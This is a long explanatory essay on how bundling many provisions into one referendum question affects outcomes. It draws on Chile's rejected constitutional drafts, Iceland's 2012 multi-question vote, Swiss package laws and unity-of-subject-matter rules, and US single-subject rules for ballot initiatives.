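Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez studied voters' choices instead of asking for their reasons. In a national face-to-face survey during the campaign, they showed each person four pairs of imaginary constitutions and asked which of each pair they preferred. The texts varied at random on four matters: the character of the state, the legislature, pensions, and the balance between property and the environment. If a clause put people off, they would choose texts containing it less often. Publicly backed pensions and stronger environmental protection made a text more popular. The draft's versions of the state and the legislature made no statistically significant difference. People who planned to vote Reject were largely indifferent to all four matters, except that they liked a unitary state.

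Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez conclude that dislike of the content did not dominate the vote. They acknowledge that they tested only four items from a very long text. Their averages could also hide a coalition of minorities. Suppose three groups each make up 21% of voters, and each finds a different clause unacceptable but likes everything else. Each disputed clause then has 79% support, yet 63% vote No. Two-thirds of No voters like each disputed clause, so an average might show little hostility to it. The political scientists Eduardo Alemán and Patricio Navia, whom the two researchers quote, believe that something like this happened in Chile.

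### A second draft from the other side

Many people voted No in the hope of a better draft. In the final weeks, according to the polling firm Datavoz (2022), the governing parties pledged to amend the draft if it passed, and President Gabriel Boric promised a new convention if it failed. Social Europe's *The explicable non-death of neoliberalism in Chile* calls a new convention an unwritten third option, a "do-over". These voters saw the fallback as another attempt, although by law it was the 1980 constitution.

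The result gave the next drafters little guidance on which articles to change or in which direction, so politicians had to turn to polls. Three days after the vote, Panel Ciudadano UDD's *Estudio Panel Ciudadano Post Plebiscito de Salida* (2022) asked 1,008 people about a new convention. On reserved indigenous seats, 42% wanted about half the previous 17, 32% wanted all 17 and 26% wanted none.

Appointed experts wrote the initial text of Chile's second proposed constitution, and an elected council, where the right had won decisively, then revised it. Voters rejected that proposal too, by about 56% to 44%, on 17 December 2023.

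Parts of this draft were popular as well. In July 2023, IPP UNAB's *Resultados sondeo Caminos Constituyentes* (2023) found 80% support for an article letting people choose between state and private health systems. In a later Cadem poll reported by Mediabanco, 85% considered free choice in health, education and pensions a reason to vote for the draft, while 61% considered the risk to legal abortion a reason to vote against it. *Gambling on the Constitution* (2024) tested provisions in four policy areas with the same kind of experiment as in 2022. Most voters disliked a clause protecting unborn life, which would probably have restricted abortion, but they generally supported the other provisions. The study concludes that this clause was pivotal, which is the best evidence from either vote that one provision led voters to reject a whole draft. It also concludes that the right-wing drafters had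 misjudged how much voters would accept.

Together, the two defeats suggest that voters wanted something between a left-wing text and a right-wing one, which neither result could establish alone. But they still don't show drafters which articles to keep. Opponents of the second draft disagreed about what was wrong with it, so a change that satisfied one group would have annoyed another. In August 2023, while the council was still working, Panel Ciudadano UDD's *Plebiscito 2023* (2023) reported that 54% of opponents called the draft a step backwards, biased or only for the elite, while 15% objected that it was a left-wing constitution.

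In October 2023, 63% of the people polled by Ipsos (2023) still thought Chile needed a new constitution. But after voters rejected a second draft that December, Boric ruled out a third attempt, Common Dreams reported. Couso (2024) asks whether a ratifying referendum is a suitable way to finish writing a constitution.

### Distrust, the government and compulsory voting

The first defeat has several possible explanations besides bundling. Boric's government openly backed the draft, and the president's approval fell from 50% to 37% between March and September 2022. Support for the draft closely tracked his approval. In Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez's models, a one-unit rise in support for the government was associated with a 56% increase in the chance of voting Approve, compared with 5% for a shift of one standard deviation to the left. The two steps differ in size, so the comparison exaggerates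 the difference, and left-wing voters had reasons to like both Boric and the draft. The link with government support is still strong, yet only 11% of Reject voters in the CEP survey gave the government as one of their two reasons. Voters may underestimate how much their view of the government influenced their vote, or prefer not to admit it.

Boric's unpopularity cannot explain the second defeat, though, because the president's opponents dominated the council that wrote that draft.

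Distrust of the convention probably cost the 2022 draft a lot of support. It was the top reason for rejecting the draft in the CEP survey, and it made criticism easier to believe. Good Authority, a political science site, describes an experiment with 1,204 people that August. Calling the draft extreme and divisive increased opposition, while calling it reasonable and consensual did not increase support.

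Compulsory voting brought in about five million people who did not usually vote. In a survey by Panel Ciudadano UDD just before the 2022 vote, they favoured Reject by 78% to 22%, while habitual voters split 51% to 49% for Approve. According to Good Authority, compulsory voting widened the defeat but probably did not cause it. The survey makes this less certain, because habitual voters were almost evenly divided. By August 2023 the two groups had nearly converged, with 38% of habitual voters and 34% of the others opposed to the second draft, so compulsory voting is a poor explanation for its defeat.

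Bundling alone is also a poor explanation for Chile's rejections, because nearly all new constitutions go to voters as packages and nearly all of them pass. Bundling turns a strong objection to any part of the package into a vote against all of it. Separate questions help only if voters object to a particular provision. In 2022, someone who wanted to punish Boric or the convention could have voted No to every question. In 2023, a separate question on the unborn life clause could have removed it and perhaps saved the rest. The case against bundling is therefore stronger for the 2023 vote than for the 2022 one.

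### Iceland's six questions

Ten years earlier, Iceland had tried a different kind of ballot. A council of 25 citizens wrote a draft constitution, using suggestions from Facebook and Twitter, and on 20 October 2012 voters answered one question about the draft and five about particular matters. Statistics Iceland's *Referendum 20 October 2012* (2013) describes the vote as advisory. About 49% of registered voters took part. National Electoral Commission's *Outcome of the counting of votes cast in the referendum* (2012) gives these totals, from which the percentages follow:

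| Question | Yes | No | Yes, among those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the council's proposals as the basis of a new constitution? | 73,408 | 36,252 | 66.9% |
| Make natural resources that are not privately owned national property? | 84,633 | 17,441 | 82.9% |
| Include provisions on a national church? | 58,354 | 43,861 | 57.1% |
| Let voters choose individual candidates more than at present? | 78,356 | 21,623 | 78.4% |
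| Give votes from all parts of the country equal weight? | 66,554 | 33,536 | 66.5% |
| Let a certain proportion of voters demand a referendum? | 72,523 | 26,402 | 73.3% |

The church result was the most useful. The council's draft no longer named the Evangelical Lutheran Church as the national church, and voters backed the draft but asked for a national church provision. If the ballot had asked only about the draft as a whole, a Yes vote would have looked like approval of the omission.

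The totals also show that some people split their votes. Statistics Iceland (2013) counted 114,570 valid ballots. The 36,252 votes against the draft and the 84,633 for national ownership of resources together exceed that number by 6,315, so at least that many people must have rejected the draft but supported the provision. By the same arithmetic, at least 17,192 people supported both the draft and a provision on the church. In Chile, researchers had to estimate such combinations from surveys.

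Still, Parliament chose the five topics, and voters had no separate say on anything else in the draft. The wording also left a lot open. For example, most voters wanted a right to demand referendums, but the question did not specify how many signatures that should take.

On voting day, Rappler reported fears that politicians would ignore the result, and the draft never became law. In Iceland, a constitutional amendment needs the approval of two successive parliaments, with an election in between. Parliament did not bring the draft to a final vote before the election of April 2013, and the parties that won did not take it up again. Icelanders could not enforce the result, although they had expressed their views more clearly than Chileans later would in a vote that decided whether the text became law but gave them no way to explain their choice.

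### Must voters take a constitution whole?

The main defence of a single question is that a constitution is a bargain whose parts depend on each other, so separate votes could break it up or leave it incoherent. European rules on unity of subject matter reflect this argument to the extent that they exempt a total revision.

Some articles in Chile's 2022 draft did depend on each other. The draft replaced the Senate with a weaker regional chamber. If separate votes had abolished the Senate but rejected the new chamber, the regions would have lost one form of representation without gaining the other. Those two changes belong in one question, like the bus service and its tax. But the clause on animals would work equally well with or without a Senate. The defence justifies grouping related articles, but not putting all 388 to a single vote.

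Chile's politicians did not behave as if the parts were inseparable. Before the 2022 vote, the governing parties promised to amend the draft after approving it, and Congress lowered the majority needed to amend the old constitution to four-sevenths. *Constitutions as moving targets* adds that Chile had already met, or was close to meeting, several demands behind the campaign for a new constitution, for example through court rulings on social rights and laws on abortion and same-sex marriage. Defenders can reply that legislators and judges can adjust one part to fit another, while voters answering separate questions cannot. (Voters had doubts about this remedy: in UNAB's *Resultados sondeo Caminos Constituyentes 2022* (2022), 49% disagreed that Congress would manage to fix the draft's faults before they took effect.)

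Protecting the bargain is a weaker reason for asking a single question when one side can write the text without the other. The right could not block anything in the 2022 convention and controlled the council in 2023. Both times, the single question protected a deal that left out people whose votes were needed to pass it.

Iceland's format is a compromise, with one vote on the main text and a few on the most disputed matters. It was easier to use in Iceland because the vote was advisory, so parliament could still have reconciled the answers before passing anything. If the answers were binding, the drafters would have to prepare for every combination in advance. With five extra yes-or-no questions, they would have to write 32 possible constitutions and make sure each one worked.

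## Switzerland's package laws and the rule of unity of subject matter

Swiss voters face packages far more often than Chileans or Icelanders, because they can reject almost any law their federal parliament passes. Under the 1999 Swiss constitution, a federal act goes to a popular vote, called an *optional referendum*, if 50,000 voters or eight cantons request one within 100 days of the act's publication. A simple majority of voters decides.

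Petitioners can challenge only the whole act, not individual articles, even when parliament has used one act to amend several unrelated laws. In 2015 parliament debated a bill on debt collection that also made small corrections to the code of civil procedure. One member asked how the ballot question would be worded if people petitioned only because of the corrections. The lower house kept the corrections by 94 votes to 92, according to *Bundesgesetz über die Steuerreform und die AHV-Finanzierung*, a legal opinion by the government's law office (Bundesamt für Justiz, 2018).

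### A strict rule for initiatives and a loose one for laws

The main legal limit on such packages is unity of subject matter. The constitution expressly requires it only for partial constitutional amendments, which include nearly all federal initiatives. Parliament must declare an initiative wholly or partly invalid if it breaks the rule. Under the *Federal Act on Political Rights*, an initiative complies if its parts are intrinsically connected.

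Lawyers derive the rule for ordinary laws from Article 34, which protects citizens' freedom to form an opinion and express it accurately in a vote. Kley (2019), in *Die Einheit der Materie bei Bundesgesetzen und der Stein der Weisen*, dates the rule's extension to federal acts to 1949. Scholars disagree about how strictly it applies to these acts, and at least one considers it only a political maxim for them.

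The Bundesamt defends the looser standard for laws by comparing how laws and initiatives are made. A small group can write an initiative without wide debate, and voters must then accept or reject it as written. A law goes through public consultation, committees and two chambers, and legislators can't negotiate a compromise unless they are free to combine measures. This is a good reason to give legislators more room, but the long process also gives more people a chance to add provisions that benefit themselves.

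Parliament has applied the rule of unity of subject matter more strictly to popular initiatives than to its own laws. In 1995 it invalidated an initiative that would have cut military spending and moved part of the savings to social security, because it found too little connection between the two. In 2018 it passed a law that covered both corporate tax and pensions.

The Bundesamt quotes a test from the legal scholar Pierre Tschannen. Provisions may share a vote if they fall within one theme, pursue one aim, or if one is a plausible means to another. They may not if the connection looks artificial or is purely a voting tactic. The Federal Supreme Court describes its own standard as mild and weighs the circumstances of each case, but it has still ruled against packages from the cantons:

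- Neuchâtel's parliament passed a corporate tax reform and a law on childcare places, and provided that neither could take effect without the other. The canton argued that both would improve conditions for the economy. The court answered that many other laws would serve that aim too, and found a violation.
- Appenzell Ausserrhoden combined a plan for spending its share of the National Bank's gold profits with a lasting change to its tax law. The court held that the windfall was merely the occasion for the tax reform, and that "securing the public finances" was too broad an aim to hold the two together.

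An older ruling was more permissive and allowed a canton to combine related projects for regional or social reasons, so that every part of the population benefited.

Swiss courts cannot use this case law to stop a federal package, because they cannot strike down federal acts. Parliament decides for itself whether its laws have enough unity of subject matter.

The written European standard is similar. The Venice Commission's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022), guidelines from the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, requires "an intrinsic connection between the various parts of each question", so that voters do not have to accept or refuse unrelated provisions as a whole. The code exempts total revisions of a constitution or a law, and treats revising several chapters at once as a total revision.

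Drafters who rewrite the whole text may therefore combine hundreds of unrelated changes, even though combining just two would otherwise break the rule. In Switzerland the exception is justified because a total revision of the constitution has to go through a much more demanding process than an initiative does. The code's exception doesn't require a more demanding process, so a drafter could in principle escape the rule by expanding a package into a rewrite of the whole text.

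### The tax and pension deal of 2019

In 2017 Swiss voters rejected two large reforms. In February, 59.1% voted against a corporate tax reform that would have abolished special low rates for some international companies and given businesses new tax breaks in return. In September, 52.7% voted against a pension reform. It would have raised women's retirement age from 64 to 65 and lowered the rate at which people convert occupational pension savings into a pension, while paying new pensioners 70 francs more a month from the state scheme, the AHV. After the votes, foreign governments still objected to the special tax rates, and the AHV still needed money.

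The government's next tax bill came with higher child allowances to compensate the public for the lost revenue. On 24 May 2018 a committee of the upper house, the Council of States, replaced the allowances with money for the AHV pension fund. The fund would receive one franc for every franc the authorities lost in tax, or roughly 2 billion francs a year. The money would come from the federal government and from higher contributions by employers and employees.

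The next afternoon, a Friday, the committee asked the Bundesamt whether this was compatible with unity of subject matter, and gave it until noon the following Thursday to answer. The Bundesamt had no objection to the committee's changes on company tax, but called the link with pensions a borderline case because the subjects were different and the connection was hardly obvious. However, the pension part dealt only with funding and did not change the retirement age, so it could be seen as social compensation for the tax losses. On balance the Bundesamt considered that argument defensible, but added that two separate bills would let voters express their views better.

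The package resembled the one the court had disallowed in Neuchâtel, but with pensions instead of childcare. A cantonal parliament that passed a package like it would have taken a serious legal risk.

In Rhinow and Kley's *Streitgespräch* (2019), a debate between two constitutional lawyers, René Rhinow objected that voters should not be forced to approve something they don't want. Andreas Kley agreed that the subjects were fundamentally different but thought parliament was allowed to combine them. Kley's *Harmonie der Gegensätze* (2019) collects some harsher descriptions from newspapers, including "political rotten meat".

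Kley's main defence of package laws, in *Kompromiss* (2018), is that parliament's job is to gather different political views and bundle them into something a majority can support. He argues that critics who see trickery here misunderstand that job. No Swiss party has a majority, so parties have to make deals, and a deal must then survive a possible referendum. The economist Jürg Niehans had made the related point in 1995 that some voters want one measure only if another passes too, and the Bundesamt found this plausible.

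Niehans's argument is the same as the one about the bus service and its tax. It holds for voters who saw the pension money as something given in exchange for the tax reform, but it doesn't hold for those who wanted one half and not the other. Many opponents were in the second group. Left-wing groups collected signatures because they opposed the tax breaks, while young politicians from the centre and right did so because they opposed the pension money, which they thought would postpone a proper pension reform at younger workers' expense.

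On 19 May 2019 the package passed with 66.4% of the vote. Both halves had changed since voters rejected the earlier versions in 2017, so the result doesn't show that bundling made the difference. The new tax reform was less generous to companies, and the pension half no longer raised anyone's retirement age. The total also doesn't show how each half would have done alone. Two-thirds of voters may have wanted both, or one-third may have wanted only the tax reform and another third only the pension money, in which case both would have failed separately.

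The deal was at least not a rider, since both subjects were in the act's title, the parties defended the exchange openly, and each side gave something up. Two separate bills would have given voters a freer choice, but each camp could then have voted for its own half and against the other's.

### What compensation can buy

Häusermann, Kurer and Traber (2019), in *The Politics of Trade-Offs*, tested whether compensation inside a package makes people accept cuts they dislike. They surveyed Swiss citizens about pension reform with a conjoint experiment, the method Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez later used in Chile. Respondents compared reform packages with varying components, some of which cut benefits while others increased them.

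Adding benefits strongly improved the prospects of reforms that also contained cuts. Häusermann and colleagues stress that the compensation has to reach the groups who would otherwise oppose the reform. Suppose 40% of voters accept a cut, 25% narrowly oppose it and 35% would never accept it. A benefit that wins over the 25% turns a 60 to 40 defeat into a 65 to 35 victory, whereas spending the same money on the first group changes no votes.

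The experiment is good evidence that people weigh a package's parts against each other instead of voting No as soon as they find something they dislike. But compensation can't guarantee a majority, because some voters oppose the compensation itself. The actual 2017 reform offered 70 francs a month and still lost. Much of the right campaigned against the 70 francs, while some on the left would not accept a higher retirement age for women, whatever the compensation.

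Parliament then split that package. In September 2022, a reform of the AHV alone, which also raised women's retirement age to 65, passed with about 50.5% of the vote. Two years later, 67.1% of voters rejected a separate reform of occupational pensions. Splitting the package probably allowed the AHV reform to pass, but the margin was so small that almost anything could have been decisive.

Separate votes on pensions have also produced something close to the unfunded bus service. On 3 March 2024, 58.2% of voters approved an initiative for a thirteenth monthly AHV payment each year, and 74.7% rejected another that would have saved money by raising the retirement age. The initiatives came from opposing camps and nobody had designed them as a pair, but parliament then had to look for money to fund the extra payment.

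### Two climate laws

After a defeat, legislators can also remove a law's burdens instead of compensating voters for them. On 13 June 2021 voters narrowly rejected a revised CO2 Act, which combined several levies with funding for climate projects. Two years later they approved a narrower climate act.

| | CO2 Act, 2021 | Climate act, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main contents | A higher ceiling for the levy on heating fuel, a new levy on air tickets, dearer petrol, a climate fund | A target of net-zero emissions by 2050, subsidies for new heating systems and clean technology |
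| New levies | Yes | None |
| Yes votes | 48.4% | 59.1% |
| Turnout | 59.7% | 42.5% |

Opponents of the first law could appeal to drivers, people who flew and households with oil heating, who each had a different reason to vote No. The 2023 act gave voters much less to object to, because it offered up to 3.2 billion francs in subsidies and left most decisions about how to reach the target for later.

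This comparison is weak evidence that smaller packages do better. The second law was narrower, but it also cost voters less, and a law containing only a petrol surcharge might have done worse than either. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had also made dependence on imported oil and gas a security issue, an argument that supporters of the climate act used heavily. The 2021 ballot had included two initiatives against pesticides, which brought out rural voters who were sceptical of the CO2 Act. The margin was about three percentage points, so their turnout alone could have tipped the result.

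The later legislation is more informative about packaging. In 2024 parliament passed another revision of the CO2 Act without new levies, and nobody forced a referendum on it. Switzerland has now adopted most of the climate programme in two instalments, without the parts that would have cost voters money directly. It is doubtful that this will be enough to reach net zero, and supporters of the 2021 law would say it needed the levies to work.

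### Four decrees for the European Union

Switzerland's largest current package is Bilaterals III, a set of agreements with the EU. Switzerland is not an EU member and relies on separate treaties for access to parts of the EU's single market. The new agreements would add common rules for updating those treaties and settling disputes. The agreements are 2,228 pages long, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss senators flex muscles over EU treaty package* (2026).

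The government has divided the package into four federal decrees. The first, on "stabilisation", covers the existing treaties, including those on free movement of people and land transport. The other three cover new agreements on electricity, food safety and health. According to a fact sheet from the foreign ministry, the EDA, the new agreements can take effect only if the stabilisation part does. But voters could approve stabilisation and reject any or all of the others. The ministry justifies the division on the grounds of unity of subject matter.

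The four Yes-or-No questions have 16 possible combinations of answers but only nine possible legal results. If stabilisation fails, all four proposals fail. If it passes, the other three can be accepted or rejected in eight combinations. This is a sensible way to handle provisions whose dependence runs in only one direction, because no new agreement can take effect without the rules it relies on, and voters don't have to answer the conditional questions of a contingent ballot.

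The first decree is still a very large package. Voters who want easier trade but not the immigration rules can't accept one without the other. Europa-Magazin (2026), a Swiss publication critical of the treaties, argues that the agreements change so much that even several votes would not satisfy unity of subject matter. It calls for mandatory votes on every affected article of the constitution first. This would give voters far more control over the details, but Switzerland would have to go back to the EU whenever one article failed, and the EU has no obligation to accept what is left. The 2019 deal was not a treaty, so parliament could have split it without asking anyone.

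The stabilisation decree also contains compensation of the kind Häusermann and colleagues studied. *Switzerland's upper house puts its stamp on the EU deal* (Le News, 2026) reports that the Council of States backed domestic measures on wages and better protection against dismissal, which matter to trade unions. The council also backed a possible levy on immigration and stricter conditions for permanent residence, which are concessions to a different group. The government warned that one of these concessions, a blanket exclusion of people on welfare, would break the agreement on free movement.

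By late 2026, the fiercest argument was about which majority to require. The government wants an optional referendum, which needs only a majority of voters. Others want to require a majority of the cantons as well. The EDA argues that the constitution requires this only for joining a supranational community or an organisation for collective security. Those who disagree can point to three agreements that parliament sent to a mandatory referendum under the previous constitution, although its text did not require one.

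The Council of States approved the package in principle by 29 votes to 15 (Swissinfo, *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package*, 2026). By 1 October it had passed every decree except the one on electricity (Manser, *Ständerat heisst alle Bundesbeschlüsse des EU-Pakets gut*, 2026). But it also voted to require a majority of cantons. In November a committee of the National Council, the lower house, backed the same requirement for the stabilisation part (Meier, *Nationalratskommission will Volks- und Ständemehr für Bilaterale III*, 2026). The full National Council was due to debate the package in its winter session, and the Council of States was to begin on electricity in December.

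The required majority affects how much unpopular content a package can include. Small rural cantons tend to be more sceptical of the EU, and *Neue Zahlen zu den Bilateralen III* (Kleinschmidt, 2026) reports an estimate that the agreements would need close to 58% of the popular vote to be reasonably sure of winning most cantons. A package with 60% support could lose nine points over an unpopular clause and still pass a 50% threshold, but it could lose only two if it needed 58%. A tougher majority rule therefore puts more pressure on drafters to leave out unpopular clauses or add more compensation.

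### A counter-proposal instead of a No

Some cantons also let people who dislike part of a law propose an amended version, through a *constructive referendum*. If they collect enough signatures, voters decide on both versions. The canton of Bern, which calls this a *Volksvorschlag* ("people's proposal"), introduced it with its constitution of the 1990s and requires 10,000 signatures. The ballot has a question on each version and a tie-break question in case both pass. Nidwalden has a similar procedure.

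The constructive referendum is a direct remedy for riders. In the road repair example, every bloc preferred the package with the tax exemption to no law, so an ordinary veto could not remove the exemption. With a constructive referendum, opponents could propose road repair alone. Two of the three blocs would prefer that to the package, so it would win the tie-break.

Homeowners objected to two parts of Bern's 2011 energy law, a new levy on electricity and compulsory energy certificates for some buildings, and put forward a version without them. Voters chose that version, so the canton got most of its new law, whereas a simple No would have blocked all of it.

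The procedure doesn't always produce a clear result or a new law. In February 2011, a counter-proposal with a larger cut in vehicle tax beat the Bernese parliament's version by 363 votes in the tie-break. A court ordered a recount, but some municipalities had already destroyed their ballot papers, so the canton had to repeat the vote in 2012. The counter-proposal won again. On 19 May 2019, the day of the federal tax and pension vote, Bernese voters rejected both a law cutting social assistance and a counter-proposal that would have improved that assistance, so the old law remained in force.

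Petitioners who write a counter-proposal also become agenda setters, because they choose one alternative out of many. They may use it to undo a bargain as well as to remove a rider. For example, Blocs 1 and 2 could drop Bloc 3's project from the three-way deal. Several groups may also submit counter-proposals at the same time. With two counter-proposals to one law, the ballot needs three Yes-or-No questions and three comparisons if voters are to rank every pair. Zurich adopted the constructive referendum in its 2005 constitution but abolished it in 2012, after such ballots had proved complicated.

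The Social Democrats proposed the same right at federal level. The government and parliament opposed their initiative, warning that it would unravel compromises and confuse voters, and on 24 September 2000 65.9% voted against it. Had it passed, left-wing opponents of the 2019 deal could have proposed the pension money without the tax breaks, and the young opponents on the other side could have proposed the tax reform without the pension money. Voters could then have chosen between the halves, and the parties, knowing this in advance, might never have made the deal.

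## Single-subject rules for ballot initiatives in US states

In most US states that allow ballot initiatives, a court can block one that covers more than one subject, so judges may decide whether the public votes on it. American voters who face an overloaded initiative usually have to rely on a judge, whereas in a few Swiss cantons, people who dislike part of a law can put their own version on the ballot.

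### How the rule reached the initiative

The idea behind the Roman ban of 98 B.C. reappeared in colonial America. In 1702 Queen Anne told Lord Cornbury, the governor of New Jersey, not to combine in one act things that had "no proper relation" to each other. New Jersey used almost the same words in its 1844 constitution, which contained the first general single-subject rule in any state. Louisiana and Texas adopted similar rules in 1845. Marshfield counts 38 states with a rule for their legislatures by 1900. In *The Single-Subject Rule*, Briffault puts the current number at 43 and mentions thousands of court decisions.

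The initiative came later, at first without the single-subject rule. South Dakota introduced it in 1898, and more than ten states had it by 1912. Ohio then became the first to apply the rule to citizens' proposals, more or less by accident. Its constitutional convention debated the initiative at great length but never discussed whether an initiative should have only one subject. The rule applied because the convention adopted a clause extending every limit on the legislature's lawmaking to lawmaking by the people. Massachusetts followed in 1918 and Missouri in 1920. California adopted the rule in 1948, after an omnibus initiative had attracted a lot of bad publicity.

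In May 2026, Marshfield counted single-subject rules in 18 of the 24 initiative states. North Dakota adopted one a month later. Steurer (2026) reports in *North Dakota voters adopt single-subject rule for constitutional measures* that about 66% of voters approved the rule, which applies to constitutional amendments proposed by either citizens or legislators. Two years earlier, voters there had rejected a broader measure that would have covered all initiatives. Counts vary with the definition; Ryan (2025), writing for Ballotpedia, expected North Dakota to be the 17th state with a single-subject rule.

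North Dakota's secretary of state will decide whether an amendment has one subject, KNOX reports. Kiowa County Press' *Voters weigh whether North Dakota constitutional amendments should be single subject* quotes two state legislators, Hogue and Ista, who disagreed about how hard that would be. Hogue called it "a common sense judgment". Ista saw no clear criteria and feared that officials would use the rule to hold back initiatives. Court rulings in other states mostly support Ista's view.

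### Divorces, canals and lost statutes

Marshfield reviewed the surviving debates of state constitutional conventions to find out what the single-subject rule was for. The states have held 233 conventions since 1776. At least 115 left a record of their debates, and 63 of those records mention the rule. The delegates were mostly concerned with two problems, neither of which has much to do with modern ballot measures.

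The drafters of early single-subject rules worried most about *special legislation*, laws for a particular person, company or place. Early legislatures granted divorces one couple at a time and chartered companies one by one. At Pennsylvania's convention of 1837, a delegate recalled a bill that opened a road in Bedford County and also divorced a man from his wife. Legislators could easily trade such favours. Indiana's "Mammoth Bill" of 1836, which helped to bankrupt the state, began with two canals but grew to eight projects, including a railroad and a turnpike, as members from other districts demanded their own.

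Delegates also complained that nobody could find the law. States generally published their acts in the order they had passed them, so a general law might appear among thousands of private ones. In 1873 New Jersey's legislature produced 1,250 pages of special laws and 100 pages of general ones. The committee that drafted Louisiana's rule objected to titles ending in "and for other purposes", which could cover almost anything. A bill with one subject and an accurate title could at least be indexed.

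Modern courts often read the rule much more broadly, as a ban on all logrolling. In *Carney*, the 2006 case about dog racing, the Massachusetts court relied heavily on speeches that delegate Robert Luce made at the state's 1917–18 convention. Marshfield reread those speeches and found that Luce blamed special legislation for nine-tenths of the logrolling and corruption in legislatures. Luce was much less worried about initiatives on "broad questions of public policy".

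This history is more convincing about why states first adopted the rule than about what it means now. New York's rule of 1846 applied only to private and local bills, and Wisconsin and Illinois wrote similar ones in 1848. Drafters therefore knew how to write a narrow rule, yet many states applied theirs to every law. Luce also wanted each initiative to be "a single, concrete proposition". Voters who adopted the rule in Arizona in 2022 and North Dakota in 2026 were presumably not concerned about private divorces. Marshfield acknowledges that recent adoptions, and California's, may have their own histories, and claims only that the rule's origins don't oblige courts to enforce it strictly, which the debates support.

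### How wide is a subject?

A court that wants to enforce the rule strictly has to decide what a subject is, and no state constitution defines one. The result depends on how broadly the judge defines the subject, which lawyers call the *abstraction problem*. Any two provisions share a subject if it is defined broadly enough. Montana's highest court pointed out that an initiative "to improve Montana's government" could amend nearly every part of the constitution. A judge who defines subjects narrowly can also split any provision into several. A ban on trapping and poisoning animals might have one subject, the killing of animals, or two, traps and poison.

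Florida's Supreme Court took the narrow view to an extreme in 1998, when it rejected a one-sentence initiative that guaranteed everyone a free choice of health care providers, which neither law nor contract could deny or limit. The court found two subjects in the words "law or contract", because a voter might want to stop the government from restricting patients' choice but still let insurers and patients agree on restrictions. That voter would have had to accept or reject both bans together.

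Marshfield objects that the court could just as logically have found a single subject, limits on the choice of provider. Under the court's reasoning, almost any initiative would also fail, because someone can always imagine a voter who wants only half of it. Marshfield gives an example based on Florida's 2024 initiative to protect abortion before viability. Suppose 10% of voters want no restrictions on abortion, 41% want access with limits after viability, and 49% want to keep a strict ban. The 10% can't vote for exactly what they want, but they much prefer access with limits to the ban, so the initiative passes with 51%. Blocking it to spare them an awkward choice would leave them with the ban, the outcome they like least.

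The initiative in *Carney* would have stopped Massachusetts from licensing dog racing and also changed the criminal law. The court asked whether a reasonable voter could "affirm or reject the entire petition as a unified statement of public policy", and decided that the licensing and criminal provisions were too different for that. The provisions belong together under the heading "the treatment of dogs", but not under the headings "gambling licences" and "crimes". A judge still has to choose the heading before applying the court's test, although the test sounds more precise than the word "subject".

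Rulings under single-subject rules are hard to predict. *Some Skepticism About the “Separable Preferences” Approach to the Single Subject Rule* (Hasen and Matsusaka, 2010) describes two initiatives that Florida's Supreme Court ruled on the same day in March 2006. The court struck down one that would have created a commission to draw state and congressional districts and required single-member districts, because it found several subjects in the measure. It upheld the other, which limited marriage to one man and one woman and restricted civil unions. A Georgia court found two subjects in a very similar marriage measure, but the state's supreme court reversed that decision.

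Washington's courts apply the single-subject rule less strictly. In 2003 they heard a challenge to an initiative that banned both certain traps and certain poisons. Opponents pointed out that a voter could support one ban without the other. The court still upheld the initiative, because both bans were rationally connected to regulating methods of trapping and killing animals.

Marshfield would have other states copy this approach for general policies but keep strict review for initiatives that single out particular people or places, such as one that legalises marijuana but lets only four counties license and tax it. Voters in those counties have a private reason to support the package, while everyone else might want legalisation without the privilege. Strict review would also apply to a 1994 Florida initiative to restore the Everglades at the sugar industry's expense. Florida's court blocked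 it because many people who wanted the wetlands restored might not want a single industry to pay. That reason is much better than the one the court gave in the health care case, because the initiative put a cost on a specific group that would probably be outvoted.

Under lenient review, however, a sponsor who can choose a heading such as "transport" can attach the tax exemption in the road repair example, and no court will remove it. Strict review can also cause the problem it punishes. Marshfield notes that initiatives have grown longer, some to more than 8,000 words, because officials often refuse to fund or carry out measures they dislike. Sponsors respond by specifying the funding, the responsible agency and the deadlines, and opponents can challenge each addition as a second subject.

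### A test based on what voters think

Cooter and Gilbert wrote in their 2006 draft that "Subjects are not logical, they are political," so they look for subjects in voters' preferences instead of in an initiative's wording. In *A Theory of Direct Democracy and the Single Subject Rule* (2010), they turned this idea into a test of separable preferences, which depends on whether most voters can judge one part of an initiative without knowing if the other will pass.

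The test would probably confirm the result in *Carney*, because people who want to end dog racing can say so whether or not the criminal law changes. But it might lead to the opposite result in the Florida health care case. A ban on legal limits alone could be worthless to a patient whose insurer can still impose the same limits by contract. If most voters saw it that way, the two bans would belong in one question.

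Hasen and Matsusaka reply that the test would block some good bargains. In their example with three voters, Project A is worth 100 to one voter, Project B is worth 100 to a second, and each project costs everyone else 1. Each project would fail 2 to 1 alone, but the two together would pass 2 to 1, with a total gain of 196. Nobody's view of one project depends on whether the other passes, so the test would forbid the package and the group would lose that gain.

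If the gains are smaller, the same kind of deal can pass and still leave the group worse off overall, as when two blocs wrote a bill that hurt the third. The test would forbid both deals because it measures whether opinions are connected, not how strong they are.

Cooter and Gilbert (2010), in *Reply to Hasen and Matsusaka*, accept that some logrolls are beneficial but argue that courts should focus on the average one. Bargains tend to be efficient when the people affected can negotiate easily. Thousands of voters can't negotiate with each other, and the sponsor, who writes the deal alone, doesn't represent them. Cooter and Gilbert conclude that the average logroll in an initiative is probably harmful.

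The argument does not fully support that conclusion. A deal that nobody negotiated will rarely be the best one available, but it may still be better than the existing law, and it passes only if a majority thinks so. Hasen and Matsusaka add that sponsors often build coalitions between different groups, if only to share the cost of getting on the ballot. Neither side has data on the average logroll.

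The practical objections are more serious. Judges would have to learn voters' preferences mainly from polls, whose results vary with the wording of the questions. Campaigners who knew that a case would depend on polling could try to change the answers. Hasen and Matsusaka imagine an advertisement telling people that same-sex marriage and civil unions are the "same issue". Many people have no settled opinion on a subject like redistricting. A judge with two contradictory polls would have to guess, and might guess in favour of the result he or she preferred.

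The test can also produce odd results when the polling is clear. Suppose a large majority wants to vote on marriage and civil unions together, but 51% tell pollsters that their views on the two are not linked. The judge would have to remove a measure that most people wanted to vote on. The test would not do much about confusion either. It would forbid an easily understood measure to close schools on Lincoln's birthday and build a library, but could allow a very complicated measure if its parts depended on each other.

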